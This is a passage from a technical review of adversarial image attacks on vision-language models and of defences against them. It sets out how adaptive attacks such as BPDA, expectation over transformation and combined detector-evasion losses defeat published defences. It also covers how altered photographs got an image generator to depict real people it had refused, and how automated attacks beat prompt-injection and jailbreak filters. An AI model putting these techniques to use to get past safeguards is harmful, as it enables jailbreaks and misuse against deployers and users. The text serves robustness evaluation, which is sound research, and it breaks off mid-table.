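The universal attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 9.0% with two training photographs to 42.3% with ten. Success was still rising at 20 photographs, whereas jailbreak images in Rando and colleagues' tests needed about ten requests to generalise.

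These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. A judge compared the model's description of the altered photograph with its description of the target, and Lu and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a success. On GPT-4o, 52.0% of the descriptions contained at least one of three keywords for the target image, but only 9.9% contained all three. The perturbation often added something from the target without replacing the whole scene.

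*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) covers the most recent models in these tests. Its attack averaged 66.7% over three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs of source and target images for each model, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack. These perturbations were also made for individual images.

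The evidence on closed models is recent, but none of these models was its maker's newest by December 2026. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their jailbreak experiments after OpenAI had released GPT-6, but they attacked GPT-5.6 and used GPT-6 as the judge. The evidence is strongest for perturbations made for one image or one request.

### Why misperception transfers more easily

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level visual features shared by models with different designs. Many developers reuse public encoders or train their own on similar pictures. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, call the result a monoculture, in which a perturbation that fools one encoder often fools the rest. However, the makers of closed models mostly keep their encoders secret, so the similarity is partly inferred from the attacks' success. Several of these studies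 found low success rates on Claude, which could mean that its encoder is less like the public ones, though there are other possible explanations.

Shared encoders can explain only part of why attacks transfer, because jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. A likely reason is that the two attacks need different kinds of features. An image altered so that the encoder represents it as a cat has features close to those of real cat photographs. Every VLM has learned from ordinary pictures what such features mean, so differences between projectors hardly matter. A jailbreak image can have features that no ordinary picture has, and separately trained models need not process those in the same way. UltraBreak's letter-like shapes fit this explanation, since they moved the image towards something all the models had learned to read.

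An attacker can also avoid a refusal by making the model misperceive a picture, if the refusal depends on what the picture shows. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues asked Google's image generator to place ten public figures in a new scene, and it refused every time. After they altered the photographs to resemble computer-generated strangers, it accepted 86 of 100 requests, and most of the results they inspected still showed the real person. Altering an image helps much less when the harmful request is typed as text, because the model still reads the words.

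## Why defences that pass fixed tests fail against adaptive attackers

People who propose a defence usually claim that no allowed perturbation gets past it, meaning that the model behaves properly on v₀ + δ for every δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε. For a 224-by-224 image and a budget of 8/255, that claim covers around 10^185,000 images. A fixed attack, which takes no account of the defence, tries perhaps one image per test case. If it fails, we learn that this image is harmless and very little about the others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, so one working attack is enough to refute a defence.

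Fixed jailbreak images can also stop working when the model is trained further. An extra training stage blocked Schaeffer and colleagues' image, so it would count as an excellent defence in a test that reused that image. But an attacker with the new weights could optimise a new one.

An adaptive attacker studies the finished defence to find out why the usual attack fails on it. Sometimes the model is robust, but more often the attack isn't working properly, and researchers have standard tests for the common causes. They developed most of these tests on image classifiers. The usual measure there is accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Most of the accuracy figures below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, usually with a budget of about 8/255.

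### A defence that rounds the pixels

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels (0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255) before the model processes the image. The rounding is meant to remove small perturbations.

In this example, a model receives three pixel values, 120, 60 and 100. Its score rises by 0.01 for each one-level increase in the first or third value and falls by 0.01 for each one-level increase in the second. The attacker wants a higher score and can change each value by up to 8, in steps of 2.

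Ordinary PGD leaves the image unchanged here. Moving the first value from 120 to 121 leaves its rounded version at 109, so the slope is zero. The slope is also zero for the other two values, and at nearly every value they could take. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the slope, so every step is zero. A tester who tried only this attack would report perfect robustness.

The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the score but treat it as the identity function in the backward pass, as if it had left each pixel unchanged. The slopes become +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and PGD starts to move:

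| PGD steps | First value (rounded) | Second value (rounded) | Third value (rounded) | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 (109) | 60 (73) | 100 (109) | 0 |
| 2 | 124 (109) | 56 (73) | 104 (109) | 0 |
| 3 | 126 (109) | 54 (36) | 106 (109) | 0.36 |
| 4 | 128 (146) | 52 (36) | 108 (109) | 0.73 |

The score stays the same for two steps. Then the second value crosses a rounding boundary, followed by the first. The third never moves far enough to cross one. Without the defence, the same perturbation would have raised the score by only 0.24.

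That comparison overstates the attack's strength, because two of my three values lay near a boundary. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, a push of 8 levels moves about 22% of them across a boundary, and each of those changes by 36.4 levels. The average change is 8 levels, the same as without rounding. In a model that is just a weighted sum, the defence therefore removes the gradient without weakening the attack.

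### Gradients that vanish at a rounding step

When a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients although adversarial inputs still exist, researchers speak of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues call the kind in the rounding example shattered gradients. A step that has no derivative can cause it, and so can unstable arithmetic. Their remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g is the troublesome step and f the rest of the model, and g(v) stays close to v, then

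∇ᵥ f(g(v)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(v)

More generally, the attacker runs the real step in the forward pass and substitutes any similar, smooth function in the backward pass. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a special case of this on image tokenisers, the straight-through estimator, where the substitute is the identity function.

Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes works far less well than using it only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that it failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. This probably explains why the images that Rando and colleagues made with their embedding shortcut never worked on the real model, since the shortcut replaced the tokeniser in both passes.

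Athalye and colleagues used the identity trick against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, the rounding defence above. Both defences came from a 2018 paper that proposed five ways of transforming an image before classification. The best of the five had kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, but the team's attacks reduced that accuracy to 0%.

Another defence, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers' own attack on this format left accuracy at 50%. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each hard threshold, reduced accuracy to 1% with half the perturbation limit.

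The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients deliberately. It sets all but the k largest values in each layer to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch on a different set of neurons. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the loss stayed roughly flat and then jumped, so the gradient at a single point didn't show how the loss changed beyond the next jump. They instead averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image, which reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. The designers had tested the defence with a transfer attack, using adversarial images made for an independently trained copy of the network. They considered this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed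 less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

### Defences that use randomness

Some defences resize the image by a random amount, drop random pixels or switch off random neurons. The gradient then differs from one run to the next, and a step that helps against one random draw may do nothing against another. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation, then

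∇ᵥ E[J(t(v))] = E[∇ᵥJ(t(v))] ≈ (1/n) · [∇ᵥJ(t₁(v)) + … + ∇ᵥJ(tₙ(v))]

The attacker draws several transformations at every step and averages their gradients. Suppose the slope for some pixel value averages 1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single draw has the right sign 63% of the time. The sign is right 85% of the time with an average of 10 draws, and 98% of the time with an average of 40. The audio attack that simulates five random rooms at each step applies the same idea.

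Athalye and colleagues used EOT to break a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed attacking a larger set as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left accuracy on ImageNet at 32.8%. EOT reduced it to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times it was run.

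An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker averages. The Mixup Inference defence blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the model's outputs. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations. This left accuracy at about 57%, because averaging several failed perturbations mostly gives another failed one. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the whole blending procedure, so that every step used a gradient averaged over many blends. Accuracy dropped to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

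Randomness can also make a model less reliable on ordinary inputs. One classifier in the 2020 study mislabelled between 5% and 10% of unaltered handwritten digits, depending on its random draws. Anyone could therefore cause an error by submitting the same unaltered picture until the classifier mislabelled it.

### Long chains of computation

The gradient can also disappear in a defence that repeats a calculation many times, feeding each result into the next round. If every round multiplies the gradient by 0.9, then after 1,000 rounds it is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero (a vanishing gradient). If every round multiplies it by 1.1, it exceeds the largest number that the same arithmetic can hold (an exploding gradient).

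PixelDefend, an early defence, uses a generative model in a loop to clean the image. Its designers considered an attack through the whole loop impractical and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the loop in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

Another remedy is to search only among images that the cleaning step should leave unchanged. The attacker writes v = h(z), where h always produces such an image, and optimises z. This approach worked in principle against Defense-GAN, a similar defence for handwritten digits, because its generator can produce adversarial digits. In practice, the defence's search for the nearest image that its generator can produce was imperfect, and changed the adversarial digits enough that they no longer worked. BPDA then succeeded on only 45% of digits.

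### Results that should not be possible

Many researchers mask gradients without meaning to, but they can detect the problem by checking attack results. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single large step, and a white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. Random noise should not succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. If the perturbation can be any size, every attack should succeed, because it can replace the whole image.

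Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images transferred from another model, a black-box attack that should have been weaker.

A defence that combined many networks with an error-correcting code had nearly 40% accuracy when the attack budget allowed each pixel to change by half its range. An attacker with that budget can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could do better than guess. The defence's designers still argued that they were not masking gradients, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues found that a sequence of functions and logarithms in the defence made the arithmetic unstable. They removed it and switched to a better-behaved loss, which cut accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to below 20%. They then cut it to below 5% by aiming at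 each wrong label in turn, restarting the attack five times and keeping any success along the way.

### Attacks that stop too early

A perfectly good gradient is no use if the attacker takes too few steps. A defence called Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree about the labels they consider unlikely. Nothing in its design should mask gradients. Its designers tested it with a long list of attacks, but many of these were close relatives of PGD and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues made one change after another to the attack, at a budget of 0.01:

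| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with the different attack | 0% |

The other attack starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves it towards the original, whereas PGD starts near the original and moves outwards. Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who tried only PGD might have stopped at 7% or 10%. A clue in the original results was that the defence appeared slightly more robust than the best adversarially trained model of its time, which the paper's main text did not mention.

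Sometimes the mistake is a single missing operation, as when another team left the sign function out of PGD, making each step proportional to the slope. When a classifier is very confident, the slope of the cross-entropy loss can be 0.00001 or less, so the image hardly changes. At a budget of 0.1, their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and more than 32% with another loss, although the two normally give results within a few percentage points of each other.

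### Losses that miss the attacker's goal

An attack can also optimise the wrong quantity. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) explains this for ordinary classifiers. Attackers want the classifier to make errors, but the number of errors has no useful gradient, so they maximise a smooth upper bound on it instead, and that bound can rise without causing more errors.

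Cross-entropy, for example, depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose an attack on a ten-class classifier lowers this probability to 20% and spreads the rest evenly, leaving about 9% for each wrong label. The loss is 1.61, but the classifier still gives the right answer. A perturbation that left the correct label at 49% and raised one wrong label to 51% would cause a misclassification with a loss of only 0.71.

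Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in the test of a defence they had expected to withstand attack. The defence trains one detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But an image can do well on that loss by raising every detector's score equally, including the correct one's, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to all the others. With thresholds that rejected 5% of ordinary images, their attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

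The choice of target answer in attacks on VLMs also affects how strong a defence appears. Rando and colleagues' images worked far more often when the target restated the request, so a defence tested only with targets that were just a word of agreement would look much stronger than it is.

### One loss for the model and its detector

Many defences add a detector, which rejects suspicious inputs before they do any harm. The attacker then has to fool the model and get past the detector with the same image. Let D(v) be the detector's score and τ the threshold above which it rejects an image. A natural loss is

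J_total(v) = J(v) + λ · max(D(v) − τ, 0)

The second term is zero once the image passes the detector, so the attacker uses none of the perturbation budget to make it look even more benign to the detector. The weight λ is harder to get right. If the detector's gradients are a thousand times smaller than the model's, the sign of their weighted sum almost always matches the sign of the model's gradient, and PGD in effect ignores the detector.

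Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, avoided the weight in one of their attacks by merging the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". Let Zᵢ(v) be the classifier's score for class i and let positive values of D(v) mean rejection. The merged classifier keeps the N ordinary scores and adds

G_{N+1}(v) = (D(v) + 1) · max over i of Zᵢ(v)

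As long as the largest ordinary score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector would reject the image. The attacker can therefore run a standard attack on G and aim for any ordinary label. On handwritten digits, this attack succeeded every time against one defence, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The same method did poorly against a detector that runs the network 30 times with random neurons switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner investigated the failure instead of taking it as evidence that the defence was sound, and found that the size of the detector's gradients varied too widely for the optimiser. They dropped the detector from the loss and attacked many randomly thinned copies of the network at once. If all the copies give an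 image the same wrong label, the detector accepts it because the answers don't vary. This attack worked 98% of the time. It needed a larger perturbation, about five times the usual size on CIFAR-10, but the change was still imperceptible. They considered this the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken.

Attackers can also evade a detector by making the model's internal values for the attack image match those for an ordinary image. One detector in the 2020 study adds noise to an image and checks how much the class scores change. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered photograph from another class and optimised the attack image until its class scores matched the photograph's. Any statistic the detector computes from those scores should then look normal. The detector caught at most 17% of these attacks, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. The encoder-only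 attacks on VLMs in earlier sections match features similarly, so they may also evade detectors that rely on those features.

*VLMShield* (2026) tests its detector for VLMs against a combined attack, which adds an evasion loss to the image attack's original loss. This is a much better test than replaying old images. But as the detector with the random neurons shows, a combined attack may fail because its loss is badly designed, even if the detector is weak.

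### Defences fitted to known attacks

Detectors trained on examples of attacks often learn features specific to those attacks. Carlini and Wagner retrained one such detector, and it caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, which was also not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

A second detector used a statistical summary of the pixels, which seemed to separate adversarial digits from real ones very clearly. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because the attacks had slightly changed the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the standard set of digits. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and real images disappeared.

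Adding a defence to adversarial training can leave a model less robust than adversarial training alone, because the defence can weaken the attacks the model trains on. This happened with both thermometer encoding and ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% accuracy to 30% under BPDA, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the random deletions, while adversarial training alone kept more than 40%.

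### The re-evaluations of 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Five gave no extra robustness and three gave a little. The other two helped only on simple data.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018, leaving out those that came with proofs or claimed only black-box security. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two were adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy, and a variant of it whose designers had tested it properly and claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual budget.

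Defenders responded to this criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no one did this in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly everyone by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A frequent mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence. ME-Net's evaluation, for instance, used BPDA but did not average over the defence's random deletions at each step.

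Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they reported on every defence they selected, including some they could only weaken. The study is therefore good evidence that published adaptive tests can mislead, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

As of May 2026, adaptive attacks still broke new VLM defences quickly, according to Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues. They add that even a defence that stops 95% of attempts may not be enough, because an attacker can try many variants in private. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

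### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues carried out a similar exercise on text. Most of the twelve defences they tested had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their own attacks mainly used two methods. In one, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks from the target's responses. In the other, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts, as in an evolutionary search. The rates below are for attacks, so high values are bad for the defence:

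| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
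| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

Attacks succeeded far less often in fixed tests. A standard set of prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate against their defence. MELON depends partly on a hidden prompt, but the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

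Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table is not a ranking. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out errors by the automated judge.

They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended models in 40 challenges and, between them, solved every challenge. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A group succeeds if any one member does, so the 100% figure is better evidence of what a determined group can achieve than of what a typical attacker can.

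### What carries over from text to images

The reasoning about fixed tests applies to any kind of input. Two of the results on text repeat older results on images: attackers can fool a model and its filter together, and training on a fixed collection of attacks does not protect against new ones.

The success rates do not apply to image defences, because they come from attacks that rewrite sentences, which have no direct equivalent for pixels. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack against only one of the twelve defences, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, and they call such attacks unreliable on text in general. Gradient attacks are the strongest tool available on images. If a well-run PGD attack fails on an image defence, and the tester has ruled out masked gradients, that failure is better evidence of robustness than a gradient attack's failure on text.

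The human testers' success doesn't transfer directly to images either, because nobody can choose 150,528 pixel values by hand. People instead contribute by working out why an attack fails and writing a better loss. The exception is pictures that contain readable text, which a person can reword by trial and error. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That may be changing, as the AI agent in *Claudini* already designs text attacks that reach a lower loss than published ones.

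Some of the text results apply directly to VLMs, because users can type as well as upload images. If a defence covers only images, a user can still try to jailbreak the model through text.

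## Defences that clean or screen the input

Some defences work on a model's input, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. They may alter the image before the model processes it, reword the question, or block input that looks suspicious. These defences don't change the weights, so an attacker with a private copy of the model can run it without them. They can still protect an online service, or a user whose model reads a planted image, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

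### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. In 2022 Nie and colleagues turned one into a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming image v with random noise η:

v_t = √α · v + √(1−α) · η,  η ~ N(0, I)

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the protected model receives the result. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the picture's content.

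The noise alone would give little protection. In the earlier weighted-sum example, a perturbation of 8/255 raised the score by 4.7. If √(1−α) is 0.5 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, mixing in the noise reduces that rise only to 4.1, and the noise itself typically shifts the score by 0.1. Most of the protection must therefore come from the denoising, which rebuilds fine detail from patterns in ordinary pictures and so tends to overwrite the perturbation. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely restores the model's response to the original image, and more often weakens the perturbation by smoothing it.

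Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure at three noise levels on their adversarial images for MiniGPT-4. The table shows the share of outputs that were toxic. With an ordinary picture, that share was 34.8%.

| Image | No purification | √(1−α) = 0.25 | √(1−α) = 0.5 | √(1−α) = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
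| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

The middle noise level brought every image to within three points of the ordinary picture, or below it. The other two levels were less reliable, and oddly, the smallest perturbation was the hardest to remove. This could be due to the particular images used, since there was apparently only one per perturbation budget.

The experiment also lacks a purified version of the ordinary picture for comparison. Leftover noise could matter, since plain random noise raised the share of toxic outputs from 29.9% to 34.5% in one test in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025). More importantly, the attacks were fixed, and Qi and colleagues warned that an adaptive attack might get past DiffPure.

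### Attacks through the whole denoising process

An adaptive attacker needs gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The original DiffPure evaluation saved memory with the adjoint method, which relies on a numerical solver to compute the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that this made the attack much weaker than it should have been. Lee and Kim instead removed the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so that they could backpropagate through the process directly. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each one.

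The results below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. ADP and GDMP are similar purifiers, while DISCO restores the image with a different kind of network.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Accuracy under it | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0% |

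*DiffAttack* (2023) reached almost the same figure for DiffPure by another route, cutting its accuracy from 70.6% to 46.9%.

BPDA, the substitution trick that broke JPEG compression, left DiffPure at 81.5%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that JPEG compression hardly alters a clean image, so treating it as the identity in the backward pass works well. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably, which makes the identity a poor substitute.

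DiffPure still has some effect, since the classifier scores about 47% with it and 0% without it. But adversarial training does better. In tests in *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), adversarially trained classifiers kept 65% to 66% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for DiffPure.

DiffPure does far worse when the attacker isn't held to a per-pixel budget. DiffBreak, which Kassis and colleagues published in 2025, makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the picture looks, not how much each pixel changes. Wesego and Rooshenas measured 0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under this attack. Such changes fall outside the budget that DiffPure's designers tested, but an attacker who plants an image for a victim only needs it to look normal.

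### Newer purifiers

Wesego and Rooshenas propose a purifier called TARO, which adjusts the image over many rounds. In each round, it denoises the image at several noise levels and moves it towards a combination of the results, so that heavy denoising supplies the overall structure and light denoising supplies the detail.

In their main adaptive test, a version with two noise levels kept 88.3% accuracy. The attack ran for only 20 steps and approximated the gradient through the rounds by a single step. When they attacked the full process, on 128 images, accuracy fell to 71.1%. This attack used AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than PGD against DiffPure, so a long PGD run through the full process might lower accuracy further. A variant of TARO that also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.5% in the full test and 90.1%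 against DiffBreak, which was run on 64 images in each of three trials. These results are promising, but they come from small samples and the defence's own designers.

Incorrect gradients have also made a purifier for CLIP look more robust than it is. CLIPure cleans the vector that CLIP computes for an image, not the image's pixels. Wesego and Rooshenas report that CLIPure's accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% fell to 0.0% once they computed the gradients correctly.

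Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, lists CLIPure among the defences that need no training, and concludes that such defences show more potential than adversarially fine-tuned models. The comparison behind this ranking, which doesn't include CLIPure, can't support it because it uses ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255 and no adaptive attack.

Scoring can inflate results for CLIP defences too. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) examines defences that correct an image's features. When tests attack even the images CLIP already gets wrong, a defended model can be more accurate under attack than the undefended model is on clean images. The paper calls this label leakage. It presumably happens because the attacker pushes the features away from the correct label, so a defence that pushes them back can reach an answer CLIP would not have found alone.

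For VLMs, *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) presents DiffCAP, which gradually adds noise to an image and compares its embeddings along the way to decide when to stop. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested DiffCAP and other purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents use. The attacker in these tests knew the defence, differentiated through every denoising step and averaged over the noise.

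That paper also tested whether its attack was strong enough. Running it for longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another, so the original attack had stopped too early on the second. A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn any page uniformly grey, yet accuracy at that budget was still 30% and 35% on a sample of 10 pages. Unless guessing would score that well, the attack was failing to find images that would have lowered accuracy further.

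*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey from June 2026, found no published adaptive attack that had broken CoDefend, a diffusion defence for multimodal models. That may only mean that nobody has attacked it properly.

### Random changes and a vote

An approach that takes less computation is to make several randomly altered copies of the image, for example by flipping or rotating it, run the model on each and combine the answers. Such changes often weaken adversarial perturbations. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), combining CLIP's predictions in this way raised accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 32.4% on ImageNet and from 1.1% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images also rose, from 68.1% to 71.5%. According to *ATAC* (2025), the gain in robustness is too limited for this defence to be enough on its own.

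Voting helps only if the attack fails on most of the copies. Suppose a perturbation fools the model on 40% of copies, independently of one another. A majority vote over five copies is then wrong 32% of the time. If the attacker raises the rate per copy to 60%, the vote is wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Expectation over transformation raises the rate per copy, and Athalye and colleagues used it to break random resizing in 2018.

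### Rewording the question

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), short for Paraphrase–Decomposition–Aggregation, varies the text and leaves the image unchanged. A language model writes five paraphrases of the user's question and splits each into three simpler questions. This model never receives the image, so the perturbation can't influence the questions. The VLM answers all 15, the language model merges each set of three answers into one, and PDA returns the majority answer among the resulting five. For instance, if an attacked model mistakes a T-shirt for jeans, one of the simpler questions might be which part of the body the garment covers.

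The tests measure whether the model answers correctly, so they don't show whether PDA prevents jailbreaks. At a budget of 2/255, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under ordinary PGD from 25% to 57% on ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures of objects, and from 45% to 75% on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs. At 8/255, accuracy with PDA was still 54% and 72%.

The adaptive attacker in the paper knows the method and looks for one perturbation δ that maximises the average loss over random paraphrases p and decompositions d:

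maximise over δ:  E_{p,d}[ L(f_PDA(v + δ; p, d), y) ]

where y is the correct answer. Three versions of the attack average over paraphrases, over decompositions or over both.

| Attack on PDA | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 57% | 75% |
| Averaged over paraphrases | 53% | 72% |
| Averaged over decompositions | 55% | 70% |
| Averaged over both | 54% | 74% |

The version that averages over both matches the defence most closely, but on each dataset one of the partial versions did more damage. This suggests that the attack was poorly optimised. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of steps or of sampled questions. Their formula also includes the whole pipeline, but an attacker can't compute gradients through all of it, because it passes written answers to GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model, and ends in a vote. The paper doesn't explain what replaced those parts.

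A more basic problem is that PDA relies on a perturbation failing on some wordings, whereas a universal perturbation is optimised to work on many wordings at once. An attack on the image encoder doesn't use the question at all, so it could make the picture resemble jeans however the user words the question. Against attacks that Xu and colleagues carried over from other models, PDA added 2 to 5 points of accuracy in one set of tests and 5 to 10 points on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, though undefended accuracy was already much higher than under PGD. A much better test would attack LLaVA's own encoder, or optimise one image over hundreds of paraphrases towards the same wrong answer. Until someone runs such a test, PDA's reported robustness is best read as an upper limit.

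### Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image

A detector can also run the model on each part of the input separately. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, do this in FlowGuard. It runs the model three times: on the question alone, on the image with a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and on the image and question together. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the answer. Call these distributions P_text, P_image and P_both. FlowGuard summarises them in four numbers:

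U_v = KL(P_both ‖ P_text)
U_t = KL(P_both ‖ P_image)
R = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image)
S = ½ · [H(P_text) + H(P_image)] − H(P_both)

KL and JSD measure how much two distributions differ, so U_v is large when adding the image changes the answer a lot, and R is high when the question alone and the image alone lead to similar openings. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four openings are equally likely in each of the separate runs (2 bits), S is +1 when the joint run has two equally likely openings (1 bit) and −1 when it has eight (3 bits).

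An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, then compares the four numbers with those of 10,000 ordinary image-question pairs. It splits the data at random and gives a high score to any point it can separate from the rest in few splits. FlowGuard blocks inputs that score above 0.5, and a blocked input counts as a failed attack.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, FlowGuard cut the success rate of Qi and colleagues' image attack from 51.0% to 6.1%, and that of Wang, Ji and colleagues' joint attack on image and text from 96.0% to 8.7%. It also cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 38.2% to 3.2%, so the detector responds to more than adversarial perturbations.

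ECSO, an earlier method in the same comparison, prompts the model to judge whether its first answer is harmful and, if so, has it answer again from a caption instead of the image. It cut the image attack's success rate to 6.7%, but a text attack that fills the prompt with fake examples still worked 57.1% of the time.

A detector's performance can also vary widely between fixed attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports perfect scores of 1.00 for its own detector on both the image and joint attacks. A rival detector scored 0.77 on the image attack and 0.06 on the joint attack.

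### FlowGuard's adaptive attacker

Yeon and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of FlowGuard and access to the VLM's gradients. The isolation forest has no gradients, so the attacker used a stand-in, the distance between the input's four numbers φ(v) and their average μ over ordinary inputs:

minimise over v:  J(v) + λ · ‖φ(v) − μ‖₂

| Weight λ | Attack success | Average detector score |
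|---|---|---|
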